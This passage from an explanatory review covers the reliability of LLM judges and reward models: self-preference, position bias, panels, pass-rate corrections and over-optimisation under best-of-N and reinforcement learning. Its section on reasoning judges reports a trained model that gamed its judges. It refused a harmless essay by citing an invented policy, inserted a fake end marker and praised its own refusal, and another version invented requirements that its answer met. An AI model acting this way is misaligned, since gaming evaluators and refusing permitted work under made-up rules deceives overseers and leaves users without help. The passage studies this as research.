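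The hard comparisons in RM-Bench showed a similar weakness in reward models, although the answers there also differed in length. Giving a judge a reference doesn't necessarily help, because the judge may then favour answers that resemble it. That seems to be why human-written references made GPT-4 worse at grading story endings in *RevisEval*.

### Preference for the judge's own answers

A judge has self-preference bias if it favours its own answers more than their quality deserves. A judge that often chooses its own answers isn't necessarily biased, since a strong model's answers may be better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate bias from real differences in quality by using only pairs of answers of roughly equal quality.

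Twenty models answered 100 questions. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored each one from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. The researchers calculated:

self-preference = rate of choosing its own answer − rate of choosing a designated answer by another model

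The self-preference score is the rate at which a judge chooses its own answer minus the rate at which it chooses a designated answer when comparing two other models' answers. The researchers designated that answer in advance, and a choice counts only if the judge makes it again when the order of the answers is swapped. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time and the designated answer 43.4% of the time, for a score of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rates of 19.3% and 42.2%, for a score of −0.229. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral.

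Some of these models were poor judges in general. When one answer was better by at least 2.5 points, only 13 of the 20 models picked it at least 80% of the time. Six of those 13 favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four favoured others' answers by more than 0.08, and three did neither.

In the study's data, a model's ability is a poor predictor of its self-preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote some of the better answers and had the most negative self-preference score. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reported the study as evidence that greater capability can make a judge more biased, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

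There are two reasons to treat the exact scores with caution. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by an average of 0.54 points when scoring the same answer, twice the margin that defines equal quality, so some pairs labeled "equal" probably weren't. Also, when people sorted deliberately difficult cases by quality, they agreed with the automatic labels 79.8% of the time.

The other reason is that the formula doesn't remove preferences for a style, although the researchers say it does. Such a preference averages out when the judge compares other models' answers, because the designated answer is as likely as the other answer to have the judge's favourite style, but it doesn't average out when one of the answers is the judge's own. A judge that prefers Markdown and writes in it would get a positive score even if it couldn't recognise its own work. This would still be unfair to other models,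 but removing the formatting might fix it.

Judges may also favour output from related models. Tech Times describes "preference leakage", in which a judge overrates a model trained on text written by the judge or a closely related model. In work on search engines, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) found that LLM judges were significantly biased towards results ranked by other LLMs.

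A reference should help when the judge would have made the same mistake as the answer it is grading, as expert references did in *No Free Labels*. It is less likely to help with essays, where a judge can prefer its own style without making a factual error. A scalar reward model writes no answers, so it can't prefer its own, but it could still favour text that resembles the output of the LLM it was trained from.

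Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by having judges compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then choosing the answer that won on most of them. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% across four biased models. The reduction for LongCat-Flash-Chat was 69.9%, so the average for the other three must have been much smaller. Asking for step-by-step reasoning sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

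### How a consistent judge can be wrong

Developers often check a judge by running it several times on the same answers. Agreement between the runs, called test–retest reliability, shows that the verdicts are stable. It doesn't show that they are valid, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to. A program that always chose the first answer would have perfect test–retest reliability, but it would be right only half the time if the better answer came first in half the pairs.

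Norman and colleagues tested the reliability of 16 judges and found less extreme cases. Qwen3-8B had a reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, but also the largest position bias and a kappa of only 0.29 on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 despite a position bias of 0.125. Repeating the test with the answers in the same order would not have revealed either problem.

A judge's ranking depends on the benchmark too. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, which measures correctness. MT-Bench also separates judges poorly, with kappas from 0.38 to 0.51, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least one benchmark of each kind, running it at least three times, swapping the order of answers and reporting kappa.

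### Close answers and human graders

Judges are less stable when the answers are similar in quality. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with SAGE, a set of 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, which is closer to a developer sampling several answers from one model and keeping the best.

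Judges compared every pair of answers in both orders. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which the two verdicts were inconsistent.

| Grader | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6 | 38.8 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3 | 43.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4 | 50.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 57.3 |
| People | 14.5 | 33.2 |

The paper's summary reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are both inconsistent on nearly a quarter of hard cases, but the results list 43.6% for GPT-5-Chat. These rates include some random variation as well as position bias. An inconsistent verdict is also less harmful when the two answers are equally good.

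The human figures come from 20 graduate students who graded a sample of 50 questions. Feng and colleagues conclude that human labels are a shaky standard. The figures do show that one person's verdict is weak evidence about which of two similar answers is better. But a different person judged each order, so the 33.2% includes ordinary disagreement between people. It doesn't measure how often one person would change their mind, and it isn't directly comparable with the figures for a single LLM.

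SAGE also measures whether a judge's verdicts on a question are consistent with a single ranking. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking is possible. SAGE counts the fewest verdicts that would have to change to produce a ranking, with ties allowed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that was about 1 of 30 on the easy set and 4 of 30 on the hard set.

Among 13 judges, those with less consistent verdicts also made more errors on RewardBench 2 (correlation about 0.9). Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign when there are no human labels. But a judge that always preferred the longer answer would get a perfect score on both SAGE consistency measures.

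### Scores that contradict comparisons

A judge can score answer A higher than answer B and then choose B when it compares the two directly. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-70B's scores conflicted with its pairwise choices for 23.3% of pairs. That figure includes pairs in which both answers get the same score but one wins the comparison. On a five-point scale this can easily happen without a contradiction, because two answers of slightly different quality may both get a 4.

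*TrustJudge* averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. Both answers get a 4 if the judge reports only the most likely score, but their expected scores are 4.4 and 3.6. The method also has the judge score on a finer scale, such as 100 points, and converts the result back to the original scale. When the judge compares two answers, the method can add up each outcome's probabilities from both orders of presentation and choose the most likely outcome.

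With these changes, the conflict rate for Llama-3.1-70B fell to 14.9%, and the share of small groups of answers with contradictory pairwise verdicts fell from 15.2% to 4.4%. Most contradictions involved ties, such as judging A equal to B and B equal to C, but A better than C. These aren't always errors, since two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. The method needs access to the judge's probabilities, which many providers don't offer.

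SAGE suggests that a judge's scores and pairwise choices conflict more often when answers are close. GPT-5-Chat's scores matched its pairwise choices for 77.7% of pairs on the easy set but only 41.5% on the hard set.

### What corrections achieve

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, including one with no bias correction. In position swapping, the judge compares the two answers in both orders, and the result is a tie if the verdicts differ. In another method, the judge reasons step by step before giving a verdict. A combined method uses reasoning, a rubric and both orders.

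The table shows percentage agreement with human labels. The MT-Bench figures cover 400 pairs, and the LLMBar figures cover 200 pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive.

| Judge | MT-Bench: uncorrected | Swap | Reasoning | Combined | LLMBar: uncorrected | Swap | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
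| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

On MT-Bench, the combined method raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5, both clearly larger gains than chance would explain. Flash then had the highest agreement of any judge, at about a fifteenth of Claude's cost. Agreement hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

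Ties explain much of the difference between the two benchmarks. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs a tie, while most of the uncorrected judges did so for 3% or 4%. Swapping raised those judges' rates to between 13% and 21%, which brought them closer to the human labels. In LLMBar, every pair has a better answer, so every tie counts as an error, and swapping lowered every judge's score. A developer should swap positions when a tie is a sensible outcome, and be careful about turning disagreements into ties when a tie isn't sensible.

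Higher agreement didn't mean less bias. The combined method increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges, with GPT-4o's length score rising from −0.04 to +0.28. It also slightly increased Claude's preference for Markdown. People who vote on MT-Bench answers may share some of these preferences, so a judge could match their votes better without becoming fairer. Reasoning alone looks like the safest method in the table because it never lowered agreement and it cut Claude's style bias from 0.68 to 0.49.

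Feng and colleagues tested another simple correction, in which the judge writes one rubric for each question and uses it for every pair. This reduced inconsistent verdicts by 16.1%, probably because the judge had been applying different criteria to different pairs.

### Panels of judges

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges. If three judges each make errors 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only about 10% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) therefore recommends giving less weight to judges with highly correlated outputs.

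Panels of judges reduced inconsistency modestly in SAGE. A panel of three strong models was inconsistent on 24.5% of the hard pairs, compared with 25.0% for its best member. With a panel of weaker models, the rate on the easy set fell from 13.3% to 11.6%. Having several copies of one model debate the answers usually increased inconsistency. For Qwen3-4B, the rate on the easy set rose from 12.9% to 33.4%.

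Majority voting is especially weak when all the judges are too lenient. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, by the AICET research group at the National University of Singapore, describes 14 judges that checked feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. The judges accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. If each judge independently accepted 75% of the incorrect feedback, a majority of the 14 would accept about 96% of it.

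The AICET team tried a "minority veto" instead, which rejects an answer if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. Under the same assumption, the veto would accept about 52% of wrong answers and reject very few right ones. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports that majority voting reduced the largest error in the team's estimates from 17.6% to 14.8%, while the veto reduced it to 2.8%. The best threshold depends on how lenient the judges are, so four out of 14 may not suit another panel.

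Panels are also part of the guidance on auditing LLM judges that Google issued in October 2026. As Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes it, the guidance has three parts:

- Run the judge repeatedly on the same output and measure how much its scores vary.
- Compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement.
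- Use at least two different models, and consider giving each criterion to a separate judge.

The comparison with experts matters most, because the other two can miss a bias that is stable or that several models share. Repeated runs should also include swapped answers, or they will miss cases like Qwen3-8B. Using a separate judge for each criterion is meant to stop good formatting from raising the accuracy score. Yang and colleagues' results make that plausible, but in the RAND study of rubrics, splitting the criteria made GPT-4.1 much less accurate at judging replies to harmful requests, so a developer should test the change before adopting it.

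### Correcting a measured pass rate

The formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues can recover a model's true pass rate from a biased judge's verdicts. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of a model's answers. Tests against human labels show that it accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If t is the true share of right answers, then:

0.70 = 0.95t + 0.30(1 − t)

t = (0.70 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.40 / 0.65, or about 62%

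The judge therefore overstated the pass rate by about 8 points.

The size of the human-labelled sample determines the margin of error. If the judge has graded 10,000 answers and people have labelled a random 200 of them, the 95% margin is about 7 points either way, or about 5 points with 400 labels. The sample also has to contain enough wrong answers, because the 30% figure comes from those alone. If nearly all the answers are right, a random sample will contain too few wrong ones, and people will have to label more.

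This is no better than ignoring the judge, because the share of right answers among 200 randomly chosen ones also has a margin of about 7 points. When the labels come from the model under test, it is better to use them to estimate the share of accepted answers that are right and the share of rejected answers that are right. In this example, those shares would be about 84% and 10%. Weighting them by the judge's 70% acceptance rate and 30% rejection rate gives 62% again, but with a margin of about 5 points from the same 200 labels.

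The original formula is more useful when labels for some models' answers are used to correct the results for others. The AICET team used a more elaborate correction this way. People spent about 200 hours labelling feedback from five models, and the largest error in the resulting estimates was 1.2%. Reusing labels saves work only if the judge makes errors at similar rates on the new models' answers, and self-preference is one reason it might not. *Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a Bayesian model that lets researchers study a judge's biases at the same time as their main research question.

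No correction works well if the judge accepts nearly everything. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, rates close to those in the AICET study, and passes 90% of a model's answers. The corrected pass rate is 0.15 / 0.21, or 71%. If the judge really accepts 80% of wrong answers, the corrected rate is 0.10 / 0.16, or 63%. A 5-point error in one of the judge's rates changes the result by about 9 points, so a developer would do better to find a stricter judge than to collect more labels for this one.

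## Choosing answers and training models by a judge's score

The corrections in the previous section work on averages. They help much less when a system picks the answers that the judge scores highest, because those are the answers the judge is most likely to have overrated.

Best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N sampled answers, needs no extra training and works with almost any model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. With a perfect judge it fails only when all N answers are wrong. A model that is right 10% of the time would succeed 81% of the time with 16 answers, since 1 − 0.9¹⁶ is about 0.81. (The next section compares selection with revising a single answer.)

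Each extra sample adds a chance of getting a correct answer, but also of getting a wrong answer that an imperfect judge scores far too highly. Over-optimisation means pushing a judge's score up until true quality levels off or falls. It comes from raising N in best-of-N and from training for longer in reinforcement learning.

### Why average accuracy isn't enough

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. The judge's scores for correct answers follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.4. Given one answer of each kind, this judge scores the correct one higher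 72% of the time. But the chance that an answer is correct doesn't keep rising with its score:

| Judge's score | Share of answers with that score that are correct (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 46 |
| 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 70 |
| 3 | 65 |
| 4 | 48 |
| 5 | 22 |

Wrong answers score lower on average, but their scores vary more, so they account for most of the extreme scores. The system is right 50% of the time with one sample, about 67% with eight, and less than 40% with 1,000.

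Yano and colleagues estimate where the trend turns with a formula, in which μ is the mean score, σ is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong:

N* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

N* is roughly the number of samples at which the highest-scoring wrong answer scores as well as the highest-scoring correct one. In the example, N* is about 23, but accuracy peaks at around eight samples and stays above 50% until N passes about 200. The formula is therefore only a rough guide to when to stop sampling. If the correct answers' scores have the larger spread, accuracy eventually approaches 100% as N grows.

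The judge's accuracy matters most on the few answers it scores highest, and a test on ordinary answers contains few of those. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that a reward model can be accurate on the answers a model typically writes but inaccurate on the ones best-of-N typically selects.

In practice, nobody knows which sampled answers are correct, so Yano and colleagues fit two bell curves to the unlabelled scores, assume that the curve with the higher mean represents the correct answers, and stop sampling when the formula predicts that more samples would do harm. This assumption fails on questions where the judge scores wrong answers higher on average, and those are the questions where a warning against more sampling would be most useful.

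### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of over-optimisation, using the gold-standard scorer and smaller proxy reward models introduced in the first section. They optimised the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-N in one set of experiments and reinforcement learning in another. As they optimised harder, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold-standard score rose to a peak and then fell.

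To measure how hard they had optimised, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-N it depends only on N:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

This grows slowly. It is 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the following formulas describe the gain in the gold-standard score:

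best-of-N: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors undo that benefit. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to N = 60,000.

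Larger proxies had a smaller β, so developers could optimise against them for longer. More preference data helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gave better answers to begin with, so it gained less from optimisation, and its quality peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller model's.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two main reasons for the gap between the proxy's score and the gold-standard score. If the proxy's score is true quality plus random noise, choosing high-scoring answers partly selects for lucky noise. Quality then improves less than the proxy predicts, but under simple assumptions about the noise, it still improves. A fall in quality requires another kind of error, such as a proxy that is wrong about unusual answers. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were better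 might reward answers that are far too long.

A common precaution in reinforcement learning is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. In this experiment, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It didn't improve quality at a given distance from the starting point, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

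The researchers also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model, and cautioned that the curves might not hold for stronger models.

### More data and other training methods

Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They found that the highest gain a proxy can deliver grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons. Their gold-standard scorer has 70 billion parameters, their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion, and N goes up to 8,192.

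That growth is slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises the square root of the logarithm by only 40%. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a model trained against a small preference dataset should stay close to its starting point. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted the data almost equally well, so the evidence for the exact formula is weaker than the evidence for diminishing returns. The trend was similar when random noise reversed a third of the preference labels.

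Over-optimisation can also happen without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train a language model directly on preference pairs, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also described these methods' results, with GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

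### Ranking answers to the same question

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over a whole dataset. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, argues that this is the wrong check for best-of-N. A judge can get a good correlation by recognising that the answers to one question are all strong and those to another are all weak, but best-of-N only compares answers to the same question.

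The paper's alternative is a within-question correlation. For each question, it subtracts the average score from every answer's score, does the same with the reference scores, and correlates what is left. It also measures recovery, which is how much of the possible improvement the judge delivers:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random choice)

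Suppose four answers have true quality of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system has to choose at random, so the expected quality is 0.74 and recovery is zero. This is true no matter how well the judge's scores distinguish this question from others.

In the main experiment, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The overall correlation with the reference scores was 0.47, but the within-question correlation was 0.27 and recovery was only 21%. GPT-5 chose the best answer 32% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice. Differences between questions made up 81% of the variation in the reference scores, so most of what the overall correlation measured doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same question.

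Ties were another problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave the same score to 67% of pairs. Five other judges scored the answers to a smaller set of 500 questions:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-question correlation | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24 |
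| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19 |

Here the overall correlation ranks the judges in the same order as recovery does, so it has some use for choosing between judges, but it is misleading as a measure of how well a judge will choose answers. It also depends heavily on the test set. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each question, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery to 67%, although the model was no better at telling similar answers apart.

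A developer can try to avoid ties by asking the judge which of two answers is better. On 7,000 pairs, this raised GPT-5's recovery from 21% to 61%. But when judges compared all six pairs among four answers instead of scoring each answer separately, recovery fell from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 80% to 69% for GPT-5. Those tests covered only 100 and 40 questions. With separate scoring, GPT-5's recovery was 80% there but 21% in the main experiment, so recovery must depend strongly on the questions or the reference scores. A developer should therefore measure it on answers like those the system will choose between.

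In the main experiment, Landesberg used the dataset's own reference scores unchanged. These scores are only a proxy for quality, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the reference scores. Such mistakes can't fully explain the low recovery, because recovery was also only 30% on 512 mathematics questions whose answers were known to be right or wrong.

### Reinforcement learning against a reference-free judge

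Best-of-N can select only from answers that the model already gives. Reinforcement learning changes the model, so it can make answers that a judge overrates much more common. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. Wang trained small Qwen2.5 models to solve the problems, using rewards from judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer.

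The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's results on 200 problems it hadn't trained on, before training and after 150 steps. In the last row, the reward came from the correct answers instead of a judge.

| Source of reward | Solutions the judge accepts (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78 → 99 | 61 → 43 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 69 → 90 | 61 → 59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66 → 78 | 61 → 61 |
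| Correct answers | – | 61 → 65 |

The judges accepted more and more solutions while accuracy stayed level or fell. There was no clear initial improvement like the one Gao and colleagues saw. In one typical case, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution that correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added these up to 31 instead of 41.

Training on the correct answers raised accuracy by 5.4 points in a larger test of 500 problems, so the judges were the reason the model didn't improve when trained on their scores. The same comparison can't isolate the judges' effect for an even smaller model with half a billion parameters, because that model didn't clearly improve under either kind of reward. Within each family of judges, the larger ones were harder to fool. All the judges are far weaker than current leading models, so the size of the effect is specific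 to this setting.

### Reasoning judges and a gold-standard scorer that was fooled

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring is harder to exploit, using an updated version of the 2022 experiment. The gold-standard scorer was gpt-oss-120b, which rated answers from 0 to 9. The team used its ratings to train smaller Qwen3 judges, some of which reasoned first while others scored immediately. They then trained three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to get high scores from these judges, and had gpt-oss-120b rate the results.

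With non-reasoning judges, the results were much like those from 2022. Most of the trained models eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold-standard scores rose and then collapsed. A larger judge delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty. Giving one judge question-specific rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised its agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 87.8 to 89.7 (on a scale where 100 is perfect), but the model trained with that judge still over-optimised.

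Models trained with reasoning judges got high scores from gpt-oss-120b as well as from their own judge. This would count as a success by the standard of the 2022 experiment. The scores had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rose sharply, so the researchers read the answers to find out what had changed.

Researchers found that a Llama-3.1-8B model had learned to trick the judges. When a user asked for 350 words on the habits that lead to success, the model refused, claiming that a platform policy forbade it. It then wrote a marker suggesting that its response had ended, followed by a favourable assessment of the refusal and an invented policy banning exactly what the user had asked for. The model used this strategy consistently in the more than 100 examples they inspected.

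True quality therefore didn't rise with the score. The study has no human ratings, but a refusal to write a harmless essay is useless to the person who asked for it. Liu and colleagues rewrote the scoring prompt several times to warn gpt-oss-120b about the trick, but the model still gave high scores.

The trick also worked on a different judge. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a fixed baseline's, the Llama model scored 89.6%, between Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder general prompts, but another version, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2%, almost level with o3. That version invented extra requirements for the user's request that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as genuine. The models trained from Qwen did less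 well on the benchmark, so not every model learns an equally effective trick.

A judge's agreement with the gold-standard scorer on fixed answers predicted these results poorly. A non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with the scorer more (87.8) than did the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge used to train the Llama model that did so well (85.9). The important difference seems to be that the reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. Another 4-billion-parameter judge, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, had almost the same agreement (85.1), but models trained with it got high scores only from that judge.

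This may be because a judge that imitates the scorer's reasoning also picks up its weaknesses, so both misjudge the same answers. The study didn't test this directly. Either way, a rising gold-standard score is good evidence of better answers only if people also read a sample of them.

### A self-judge with references

In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether references make a judge's verdicts more useful for training on tasks with no single correct answer. They compared ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, to a model that graded its own answers using references.

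The references were answers by DeepSeek-V3 to 60,000 varied instructions, and cost about $40 to generate. Nobody checked them, so they aren't gold references. Training had two stages:

1. The model learned to imitate the references directly.
2. The model wrote five answers to each instruction and then acted as the judge, comparing all ten pairs with the reference in view. The best and worst answers formed a preference pair, and a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the model to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely.

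For comparison, other versions of the second stage used ArmoRM, ROUGE (the word-matching measure), or the same self-judge without references. The table shows scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

| Training | Llama-3-8B: AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B: Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B: AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
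| None of the above | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| ArmoRM, without the first stage | 49.2 | 40.4 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
| First stage only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Both stages, ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Both stages, self-judge without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Both stages, ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |
| Both stages, self-judge with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

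Much of the improvement came from imitating the references. In the second stage, the self-judge with references did about as well as ArmoRM on Llama and slightly better on Qwen, without the preference labels that ArmoRM required. The self-judge did 2.3 to 5.6 points better with references than without them. Shi and colleagues found that the benefit was large for coding and mathematics, where a judge can check details against the reference, and smaller for creative tasks with Qwen.

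References from a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, also helped. The Llama model scored 44.4 on AlpacaEval and 58.3 on Arena-Hard when it judged its own answers against them, compared with 42.6 and 41.7 when it judged without seeing them. The AlpacaEval scores were far lower than with DeepSeek-V3's references, mainly because the model had imitated worse answers in the first stage.

These results fit VerifyBench's training check, in which more accurate verifiers generally led to better models. But the scores on both benchmarks are LLM judges' preferences. Liu and colleagues fooled a judge on a newer version of Arena-Hard, and Shi and colleagues report no human ratings that would rule out smaller gains from fooling the judge. The comparison with ArmoRM is also uneven, because ArmoRM did not have the references in the second stage.

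### What carries over to new questions

Research on over-optimisation mostly concerns wrong or poor answers that a judge accepts. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found in 814 reinforcement learning runs that a judge can do a different kind of damage by rejecting correct answers. The runs trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 if the judge accepted the answer, 0 if it rejected it and 0.5 for "I don't know", so guessing earned a higher average reward than "I don't know" only when the judge accepted more than half of the guesses.

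Each run used 750 training questions, and the researchers tested the trained models on about 750 others. The graders included the answer key, which matched text against reference answers, a judge given the references, and several judges without them. At the usual threshold, a reference-free judge based on Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70% to 80% of the answers, many of them wrong, and the models trained with it learned to answer every question. So the researchers also tried stricter thresholds, at which it accepted 50% or 35% of the original answers.

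The table gives results for Llama on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known people, places and works. True reward is the training reward recalculated with the correct verdicts, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column is the share of capitals of former states that the model knew before training but refused to give afterwards.

| Grader used in training | True reward | Known capitals refused (%) |
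|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2 |
| Qwen judge with the reference | 85.9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reference | 84.2 | 0 |
| Qwen judge, no reference, usual threshold | 81.7 | 0 |
| Qwen judge, no reference, accepts 50% | 74.3 | 88 |
| Qwen judge, no reference, accepts 35% | 69.0 | 98 |
| The model's own vote | 82.9 | 11 |

The models trained on the strictest judge's scores stopped naming the capitals of the Roman Empire, Yugoslavia and South Vietnam, but still named those of Kazakhstan and the United States. Training hadn't erased the answers. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the Llama models got 94% of the refused capitals right.

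A handful of training questions caused this. Llama could correctly name the capitals of twelve former states in the training set, but the strict judge, whose threshold was 98%, rejected eleven of those answers. For example, it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic after giving it a 96% chance of being correct.

To confirm that these verdicts mattered, Yue and Vance copied the Qwen judge's rejections at a milder threshold, where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and changed only the verdicts on the twelve questions. When the grader accepted all twelve answers, Llama refused 5% of the questions it could answer about the capitals of other former states. When the grader rejected all twelve, Llama refused 90%. In both cases, it said "I don't know" to only 6% to 8% of all test questions, so a developer watching that figure would have missed the difference. A majority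 vote of five judges didn't help, because they rejected the same answers.

By contrast, a grader's knowledge of individual answers hardly carried over to new questions. Judges sometimes rewarded wrong answers, and the models memorised them for those questions but seldom made similar mistakes on new ones. Correct verdicts from better graders also had little effect, correcting only about one extra answer in 100. Even models trained with the answer key were no better at deciding which new questions to answer than the original model was when it sampled 32 answers and abstained where they disagreed most. A reward can only favour answers that the model already gives, and the grader is not available when the model answers a new question.

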